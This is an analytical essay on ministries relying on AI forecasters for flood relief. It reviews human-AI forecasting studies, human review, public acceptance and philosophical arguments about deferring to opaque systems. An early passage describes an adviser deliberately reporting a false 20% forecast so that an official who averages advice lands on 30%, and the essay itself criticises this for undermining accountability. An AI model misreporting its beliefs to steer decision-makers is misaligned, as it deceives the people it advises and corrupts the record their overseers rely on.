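Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied a task closer to the ministry's work. Their 69 participants forecast quantities for an imaginary city, received numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. When two AI systems gave advice, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. If officials weighed flood forecasts the same way, an official who began at 10%, then received 30% from the ministry's forecaster and 40% from a chatbot, would end at about 27% if she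 gave both pieces of advice equal weight.

An adviser who expects an official to average two forecasts can exploit this by misreporting their own. Suppose the ministry's forecasting unit believes the right forecast is 30% and knows that the chatbot's will be 40%. The unit can report 20% so that the official arrives at 30%. Liu and Sinchaisri tried a policy of this kind, and it reduced the average error of the final forecasts compared with honest advice. But it would seriously undermine accountability, because the forecast log would contain a 20% forecast that nobody believed.

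Conversation makes advice harder to trace. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with an AI or human adviser about how much of £97 to give to charity. When the researchers asked the model the question directly, it gave away the full £97 all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested a figure, the average was £36.70, almost the same as for the human advisers. Unless the log contains the whole conversation, an auditor who reruns an official's question may therefore get an answer very different from the advice the official received.

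### Do people forecast better with an AI?

Early evidence was encouraging. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to reason like a superforecaster, while a control group had a weaker model that did not give forecasts. People with GPT-4 Turbo had 24% less error than the control group.

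A third group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore historical frequencies. When asked directly, this version overestimated the number of migrants by 471%. Yet the people who used it still did 28% better than the control group, so they evidently did not just copy its numbers. One question about Bitcoin distorted the comparison. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

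These results are out of date, because models have improved so much that the relevant comparison is now between an official using an AI and the AI alone. An official may forecast better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone (by about 0.23 standard deviations). The losses came mainly in tasks where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

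*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) found the same result in a small pilot with newer models. The 78 participants worked in teams of three, but each person entered a separate forecast. The questions came from the prediction market Polymarket and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

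| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI, using it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI, reasoning back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with an AI scored about 0.136 on average, hardly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. Even those who mostly adopted the model's answer lost much of its accuracy. The nine people who used the model to check an earlier guess did worse than someone who answers 50% every time, though the margin of error is wide for such a small group.

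Ming stresses the nine who reasoned back and forth. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view. But the study grouped people by style afterwards, so it can't show that teaching officials this style would make them equally accurate. Results also vary by subject. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and AI systems traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Markets that combined people and AI had the lowest error in sociology and political science, but people alone did best in psychology.

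### Does human review give false comfort?

Laws often address the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to review their output. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies ask, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject, and that the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong, a pattern known as the moral crumple zone.

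Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. Elected representatives or the public would then have to approve the plan. This is more demanding than a rule that only requires an official's signature, but it doesn't assume that human review always fails.

One reply is that agencies can design review better, for example by having officials write down their own estimates before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. Explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, and reduced it only when checking the AI was easy compared with doing the task unaided. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs meant to reduce over-reliance on 199 people and found that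 participants liked the most effective ones least.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment gave their own answers first and still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. Writing down an estimate could also make an official defend it, and the people in Ming's pilot who came to the AI with an earlier guess did worst. That pilot is too small to be conclusive, but it is a good reason to test the rule on officials before writing it into law.

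Recording an official's estimate before they see the machine's helps accountability whether or not it improves accuracy. Suppose an official writes 10%, sees the machine's 30% and settles on 25%. A committee reading the log can see how the official's estimate changed and ask why. After a few hundred forecasts, the ministry can score all three sets of numbers. If the officials' final figures are less accurate than the machine's, the ministry should stop them from adjusting the number and have them check the question, the sources and the threshold for action instead.

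The ministry can also plant errors in reports to measure how many its reviewers catch. The forecaster in the earlier example invented a source in 6% of its reports, or about 12 a year. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, about five of the reports with invented sources will still get through each year. Green asks for this kind of evidence, and an oversight body could reasonably demand it before accepting "a human checks every forecast" as a safeguard.

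None of this works if officials have already consulted a machine. An official who has asked a chatbot about the monsoon, for example, no longer has an unaided estimate to record. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) drew on 31 interviews in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often use commercial AI tools outside official channels.

### What makes citizens accept a machine's part in a decision?

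Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran one of the few experiments on general policy. In 2020 they asked 572 people in Germany to judge decisions about the European Union's budget. EU politicians made the decisions in one version, an AI system made them in another, and the two made them together in a third. Respondents rated the politicians' decisions as the most democratic. On the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, they rated joint decisions as highly as those made by politicians alone. They tended to regard decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate.

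This is fairly encouraging for a ministry that uses a forecast as advice, but less so for one that lets it trigger action automatically. However, "together" can describe anything from seriously debating a forecast to just signing off on it, and respondents had no way to know which they were approving.

Explanations raise trust in some cases. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) ran two experiments, one about a refused visa and the other about suspected welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the applicant received an explanation of the decision. The explanation raised trust more than access did, and partly raised trust in the official as well as the algorithm. The effects were not consistent across the two cases, so an explanation that reassures a visa applicant may do little for someone accused of fraud.

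Conjoint experiments estimate how much each of several features matters to people by asking them to choose between invented profiles whose features vary at random. One choice might be between an accurate system with no right of appeal and a less accurate one that allows appeals. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues used this method in Britain in 2023 to study visa and parking permit decisions. More human involvement, higher accuracy, a right of appeal, greater transparency and lower cost all raised acceptance, while sharing data or involving a private company reduced it.

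In a larger American study, Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson (2024) asked 9,030 people to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bail and bank loans. When the two performed equally well, respondents tended to prefer humans. That preference came from a subset who expected humans to perform better in real life, while a smaller group expected algorithms to perform better. Both groups wanted low error rates and similar treatment of white and minority applicants, regardless of who or what made the decision. Some of the apparent preference for human decision-makers may therefore be a belief about accuracy, which could change as evidence accumulates.

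All four remedies that governments usually propose (a human decider, an explanation, stated accuracy and an appeal) therefore have some support, though the evidence for explanations depends most on context. An appeal is the hardest to apply to the flood case. A refused visa applicant can ask for a second decision, but the river may have risen before a district could appeal against a 15% forecast. The nearest equivalent would be letting the district contest the forecast or the threshold in May.

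### Few of these studies resemble a flood forecast

Most experiments ask people to imagine a decision about one person. Respondents can picture a refused visa more easily than a probability that influences where a ministry stores food. Rystrøm and colleagues found related problems in widely cited research on AI in public administration. Of the papers they reviewed, 31% used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* (behavioural public administration) identifies automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI, and calls for more research.

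People's stated opinions of advice can also differ from how they act on it. In the charity experiment, participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but those who received either kind gave about as much as those who received none. Similarly, survey answers about a flood forecaster may not predict whether people will leave home when the ministry issues a warning.

Attitudes are changing too. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while many of them started using it. Starke and Lünich surveyed people in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so their results may not reflect what people think of an LLM forecaster today. A ministry that wants to know should run a new survey.

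### Acceptance and the right to decide

A ministry can use surveys to help judge whether its practice is rightful. Surveys can show whether people understood an explanation, which matters if the law requires reasons they can contest. They can also reveal that a particular group distrusts the system, perhaps for reasons the ministry has overlooked. Trust also matters in practice, because even an accurate flood forecast will save few lives if nobody believes the warning.

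Public approval is a poor test of whether a decision process is legitimate, because people may approve of safeguards that don't exist. Human involvement reassures citizens, but a reviewer who misses two in five errors provides less protection than they probably imagine. Stated accuracy also reassures them. Conjoint experiments present it as fact, but a real ministry may have only a vendor's claim and a short track record. A government could therefore gain acceptance without changing anything else by hiring a reviewer and publishing a flattering accuracy score.

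A majority can also approve of a risk that falls on other people. If the river districts contain 10% of the population, 80% of the country could support the ministry's use of the forecaster while everyone in those districts opposed it. Unpopularity does not make a practice wrong, either. If people reject an accurate forecaster because they overestimate human experts, following their preference could lead to deaths, and the ministry would have to explain that choice as well. Philosophical tests of legitimacy therefore depend on whether the people affected have good reason to accept a decision, which cannot be determined by surveying whether they do accept it.

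## Can it be legitimate to defer to a forecaster that nobody can explain?

Residents of the river districts would have good reason to accept the ministry's decision if its forecaster had proved more accurate than any other forecaster, but also good reason to object if nobody, including the minister, could tell them why it put the chance of a flood at 30%. Philosophers disagree about which reason should take priority. Most of them have written about algorithms that score individuals, or about government by algorithm in general, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to an LLM forecaster that advises a ministry.

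### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. He sets aside worries about privacy and concentrates on opacity. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate procedures for making decisions must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
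2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits participation and comprehension.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The workers know the company does this to save space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He thinks public administration could become similarly opaque as officials sensibly adopt one accurate system after another, until nobody can follow how the systems together reach decisions.

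Danaher believes that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so good results can compensate for some loss of comprehension. He argues against blocking systems that people can't understand, because they can, for example, help understaffed tax authorities catch evaders. But he is pessimistic about the remedies. Human review does little if the reviewers can't interpret the system, and if only a few specialists can, citizens end up deferring to the specialists instead.

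Whether an unexplainable forecaster reduces people's understanding depends on what they understood before. Few residents of the river districts could have explained the hydrologists' river model, and most people have little reason to study such models because one vote so rarely changes a policy. The understanding is lost mainly by those who scrutinise the government on the public's behalf. A hydrologist working for an opposition party could check how a river model handles snowmelt, but she has no comparable way to check a language model.

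How much residents can participate depends on how officials use the forecast. If it automatically triggers the release of money, residents have no say on the day, though they could have helped choose the threshold. If the forecast is only advice, the ministry can consult the districts as fully as before, and could also put residents' own questions to the system. Danaher's claim about participation therefore holds for only some uses of a forecaster.

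Critics have paid more attention to Danaher's claim that legitimacy requires comprehension. He says people must be able to scrutinise the factors that make a system work, not just know its general purpose. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to some further violation of the public's rights or of what the government owes them. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so critics of rule by algorithm need a different objection.

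That last step doesn't excuse a ministry, because the ministry still makes the decision and has its usual duties. But Volkov's main point is a useful test because it requires critics to name the duty that opacity would cause the ministry to breach. The ministry may breach a duty of equal treatment, for example, if it can't say why one district received food and another didn't. It may lose little legitimacy by relying on an unexplained number, though, if it can answer everything that courts, auditors and residents may properly ask.

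Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult or impossible to extract, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This approach might satisfy residents who want protection from floods, but not those who want to know who made the decision and what gave them the right to make it.

### Reasons that the public can see

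An agency has a further duty to explain itself because it acts on authority delegated by a legislature. Under one theory, which builds on the work of the philosopher Thomas Christiano, an administrative decision is legitimate only if it serves the lawmaker's ends, it rests on reasons that fit those ends, and the public has access to those reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, likewise holds that a decision fails a basic democratic test if the authorities can't connect it to relevant facts and rules in terms that the people affected can follow. Abiri considers opacity a defect however accurate the system is.

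Suppose the legislature has told the ministry to prevent hunger after floods at a reasonable cost. The ministry says it moved the food because the chance of a severe flood was 30%, above its published threshold of 20%. This reason serves the legislature's goal, and anyone can follow it. If someone asks why the ministry believed the 30% figure, it can cite the forecaster's record. A sailor can likewise trust a barometer without knowing how it works. The ministry seems to meet all three conditions without explaining the model. A visa refusal is harder to defend this way, because the applicant can fairly demand a reason specific to her case, and a statistical resemblance to people who overstayed arguably isn't one.

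Christiano also argues that people must be treated equally and be able to see that they are, which a good average score can't ensure. An LLM forecaster works from news and reports, and a poor district with few journalists may produce little of either. If forecasts for that district are less accurate as a result, its people bear more risk than their neighbours, and the overall Brier score won't show it. The ministry could publish accuracy separately for each district, though with one flood season a year, it would take a long time to collect enough data for a useful comparison.

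### The case for deferring: Raz and London

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential defence of deference in the 1980s. He argued that someone normally has authority over you if you are more likely to do what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. The ministry already has reason to protect the river districts and to avoid wasting money. If following the forecaster leads it to act in the right years more often than its own judgement would, the forecaster meets Raz's condition, even if nobody can explain how it works. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly.

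Raz wrote about authorities that issue orders, but a forecaster only supplies a probability. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski later extended his reasoning to beliefs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a version for machines called AI preemptionism. On this view, if a system reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict instead of adding the verdict to them.

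A forecaster's greater accuracy does not by itself justify deferring to it completely. Suppose the forecaster typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points and an experienced official misses it by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the best combined estimate gives the official's view about 31% of the weight, which reduces the typical error to about 8.3 points. She should ignore her own view completely only if the correlation between their errors is at least 10/15, or about 0.67.

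A correlation that high is plausible if she and the machine rely on the same reports, but not if she has just inspected the embankment. People often make good forecasts worse by adjusting them. A sensible rule might therefore be that officials follow the forecast unless they can name a fact it does not account for.

In 2019 Alex London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, made a similar argument from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to do great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge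 of causes is incomplete, and that always preferring simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this position reliabilism and describes its rationale as consistency, meaning that machine learning should meet the same evidential standards as other medical interventions. Those standards are high, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. A vendor that wants the same trust for an LLM forecaster should accept a similar risk of rejection.

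Both arguments therefore depend on a reliable record. Without one, the ministry can't show that deferring would improve its decisions, as Raz requires, or that the system has passed the careful tests London has in mind. Fifty resolved questions will rarely be enough, since it can take hundreds to detect a difference that matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a display of step-by-step reasoning can lead people to credit an AI with superior knowledge and defer to it, but neither Raz nor London would defend deference on that basis.

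A forecaster's record must also measure what the decision depends on. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on it to send them home would have put them in great danger. Likewise, a forecaster could correctly predict little hunger in a district that always receives relief, but a ministry that cut the relief because of that forecast would cause hunger.

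### The case against: Estlund, Lazar and Vredenburgh

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He argues that authority has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's.

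A forecaster has a better claim to deference than a would-be philosopher king, because anyone can compare its past probabilities with what happened. No similar test identifies the people who know how society should be run. Estlund's point also has less force when the forecast is only advice, because the minister still decides. It applies fully when officials must follow the forecast, or when they could depart from it but never do.

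Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern must use power for good ends, in the right way and with the right to do so. Citizens must be able to find out whether they do, so those in power owe them explanations. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer process to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of its choices. Lazar argues that the town has not given the constables any authority, because they can't prove they were appointed.

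Lazar would not require officials to explain a model's inner workings if they can show which rules and data it used, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. They owe this explanation mainly to the political community as a whole, so elected representatives can hear sensitive explanations in private. A ministry with a complete forecast log could provide most of this information. It would have more difficulty meeting Lazar's further demand for evidence that the system responded to features that matter to the decision, since an LLM's rationale may not reveal which features influenced its forecast.

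Lazar replies to London's medical argument. Patients can accept an unexplained treatment because trials have verified it, because they have reason to trust their doctors, and because doctors share their interest in recovery. All three reasons are often missing when governments rely on algorithms. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a score predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. The flood forecast is easier to verify, because moving food has no effect on the river and gauge readings will show whether the forecast was right. Trust and shared interests are less certain, since a minister facing an election may care more about the capital than about the river districts.

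Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. He says such a person is less self-determining than someone who understands her choices. The comparison seems unfair when the forecaster has a good record, because the horoscope reader succeeds by luck. Someone who plans her week around a reliable weather forecast is still running her own life, even if she knows no meteorology.

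In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people need to be able to influence the rules of institutions they can't avoid, plan around those rules and challenge mistakes. She calls this informed self-advocacy. The school system in Washington, D.C., for example, used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to know the rules and the reasons for them, with free help from experts, but not every detail of the calculation.

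A general description of how a system works can be enough for people to challenge its decisions. An Australian welfare algorithm assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, so many seasonal workers received wrongful demands for repayment. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own file. An LLM forecaster is harder to challenge this way, because no comparably simple rule connects the evidence to its forecast of 30%.

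Vredenburgh's standard depends on what a high-stakes decision distributes. If it distributes harms or entitlements, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. Residents of the river districts can't change their behaviour to get a different flood forecast, so planning around the rules matters less to them than to a visa applicant. But they still need enough information to challenge the ministry's threshold. If the law entitled residents to protection from hunger, the ministry would find the stricter standard hard to avoid.

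Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that an explanation is the only way to secure something important in too few cases to support a right to one. They also object to demanding more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies based on science. This objection is persuasive for flood forecasts, because governments have long relied on river models that few people understand.

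The case for deferring to a forecaster that nobody can explain is less persuasive for decisions about individuals. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people proper consideration and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. An official who refuses a visa because of a number she can't interpret may reach the right answer without considering the applicant.

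### Human experts are opaque too

Human experts often can't explain their judgements either. A 2010 review of research on judges' decisions, by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, describes a study in which judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in fact they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. A hydrologist with 30 years' experience of one river may sense a bad season coming and be unable to say why. If a ministry may act on her judgement, it seems inconsistent to forbid it to act on a machine's forecast only because nobody can explain it.

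Lazar answers that the explanations he wants don't require knowing what anyone was thinking. An institution can show what procedure its staff followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike. This is a good defence of human institutions, but Lazar accepts that algorithmic decisions could in principle meet the same demands.

The more important difference is the institutions around the hydrologist. A university trained her, and colleagues review her work. A committee can summon her, ask what she saw at the embankment and notice if she hesitates. Her employer can discipline her, and she has a reputation to protect. She can also refuse to cooperate. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within. A hydrologist can threaten to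 resign if a minister wants a low flood forecast to justify cutting the relief budget, but an official can rerun a machine's forecast until it produces a convenient figure.

Some of these safeguards have substitutes. A scored trial can partly replace a professional qualification, and a committee can get answers to some of its questions by rerunning a forecast with altered evidence. The ministry can suspend a system as it would suspend an employee. There is no obvious substitute for a person's ability to refuse, so somebody on the staff needs the standing to object in public when colleagues misuse the system.

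Scale is another difference. Lazar points out that the head of a company selling a bail algorithm can influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Ten ministries that use the same vendor may all miss the same danger, whereas ten hydrologists working for separate ministries will make some different mistakes.

Demanding technical explanations can also create a new group of experts to defer to. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that transparency rules give more power to AI experts from private companies than to citizens or officials, because those experts can interpret the disclosures and are accountable to nobody. She proposes that governments justify the decision system as a whole, in language the public can understand and against standards set through politics. For the flood scheme, the ministry would have to say which districts bear the risk of a missed flood and why that is fair.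 It could do this without explaining the model.

### Do forecasts supply only facts?

A ministry might tell its critics that the machine supplies the facts while officials supply the values. Philosophers of science have debated a similar claim since 1953, when Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis must first judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A forecaster that reports a 30% chance does what Jeffrey recommended, so the ministry still decides how much risk to tolerate. Other value judgements still affect the forecast and what follows from it.

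The question put to the forecaster reflects a view of what matters. If the ministry asks only whether the river will exceed a certain flow at the North Bridge gauge, it leaves out flash floods in hills that drain elsewhere. It also treats a flood that ruins the harvest the same as one that comes a week after farmers have brought the crop in. Scoring the forecasts for accuracy later will not reveal that the question left out some people's losses.

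The choice of outcome measure can decide who gets help. Suppose the ministry has enough supplies for only one of two districts:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe flood | 30% | 20% |
| Property lost in a flood | $20 million | $8 million |
| People left hungry by a flood | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected property loss | $6 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected number of hungry people | 3,000 | 8,000 |

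The ministry would put the north first if it counted property and the south first if it counted hungry people, so officials could agree on both forecasts and still disagree about where to send the food.

The threshold for action works the same way. If the ministry decides to count losses among destitute families double, and all the losses are among such families, its threshold drops from 20% to 10%. A forecast of 15% would then be a reason to send the supplies instead of keeping them in the capital.

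Officials can make those choices themselves, but the vendor makes others for them. The correction formula described earlier, with an exponent of 1.5, turns a raw probability of 10% into 3.6%. In the example where relief was worthwhile above 4%, the correction alone would stop the relief. A vendor that chooses the exponent to improve the average score across all kinds of question is, in effect, deciding that rare disasters deserve no special caution. Lazar argues that because officials act in the public's name, they must bring such hidden judgements into the open.

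The division between facts and values is still worth keeping as a rule about who should decide what. To follow it, the ministry would have to choose the question, the outcome measure and the threshold before seeing a forecast, and find out which errors the vendor designed the system to avoid.

### Conditions for legitimate deference

Many critics of opacity would allow some uses of an unexplained system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Whether deference is legitimate then depends largely on the conditions of use. Outcome-based and procedural theories can both support five plausible conditions, though for different reasons.

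| Condition | Flood example | Outcome-based reason | Procedural reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authorisation | A law lets the ministry use machine forecasts for relief | Legislators may notice risks that officials missed | Officials need the public's permission to rely on such a system |
| Limited scope | River floods up to four months ahead, but not visas or coups | The record covers only the kinds of question already tested | Power should extend no further than its purpose requires |
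| Contestability | Districts can challenge the question and threshold in May | Residents may know of dangers that the search missed | People should be able to challenge those with power over them |
| Revocability | Permission ends each year unless the legislature renews it | Accuracy may fall after an update | Authorisation counts only while people can withdraw it |
| Evidence proportionate to stakes | A modest record for moving food, a much longer one for evacuating a town | Errors cost more when the stakes are higher | Imposing a greater risk requires a stronger justification |

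A ministry could adopt all five conditions without settling the philosophical dispute, but the theories disagree about whether it must keep a condition that does more harm than good. On an outcome-based view, each condition is a means to better decisions, so officials may drop it in that case. If a ministry had an excellent forecaster but no legal authority to use it, then on this view the missing law would be a formality that might be worth ignoring in an emergency. Lazar rejects the idea that competence alone gives anyone the right to govern, so for him no amount of accuracy can replace legal authority.

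Coercion matters as well as stakes. Danaher describes legitimacy as something that coercive public decisions need. A compulsory evacuation or a penalty based on a score is coercive, but moving food into a district forces nobody there to do anything. Procedural theories therefore give much less reason to object to using an unexplained forecast to send food than to using an equally accurate one to send police.

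### When the opaque forecaster saves more lives

The conflict is sharpest when the opaque forecaster is clearly more accurate and lives depend on its forecasts. Suppose that years of testing on many rivers show that hydrologists give timely warning of 60% of severe floods and the machine 80%, with the same number of unnecessary warnings. The river districts have two severe floods a decade, and each one that arrives without warning kills 500 people. On average, 400 people a decade would die under the hydrologists' warnings and 200 under the machine's. Refusing to use the machine until somebody can explain it would mean about 200 more deaths a decade.

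A purely outcome-based theory favours using the machine. Lazar's theory does not forbid it, because he allows that a good enough end can override procedural objections. But he adds that the objections remain, and that this justification fails if a less objectionable method would achieve a comparable result. The ministry would therefore have to look for such a method. For example, hydrologists could investigate whenever only the machine predicts a flood. If they could confirm half of its additional correct warnings in time, using their own evidence, the number of lives that depended on unexplained warnings would fall from 200 to 100 a decade.

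The case is harder if the river districts understand these figures and still vote to rely on the hydrologists. They might invoke Raz's exception, saying that being governed by people they can question matters more to them than the best forecast. An adult can perhaps accept extra danger for herself on those grounds, but it is much less clear that she can accept it for her children, or for neighbours who voted the other way. On a procedural theory, the vote can be binding because authority comes from the people subject to it, but on an outcome-based theory it is a mistake that will lead to about 200 more deaths a decade.

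The ministry could compromise by publishing the machine's warnings and letting each household decide whether to act on them. This respects both the vote and the people who disagree with it, and it may save many of the lives that an order would. It does not help patients in a hospital or prisoners in a jail beside the river, because they can't leave on their own, so an official must still decide which forecast to follow.
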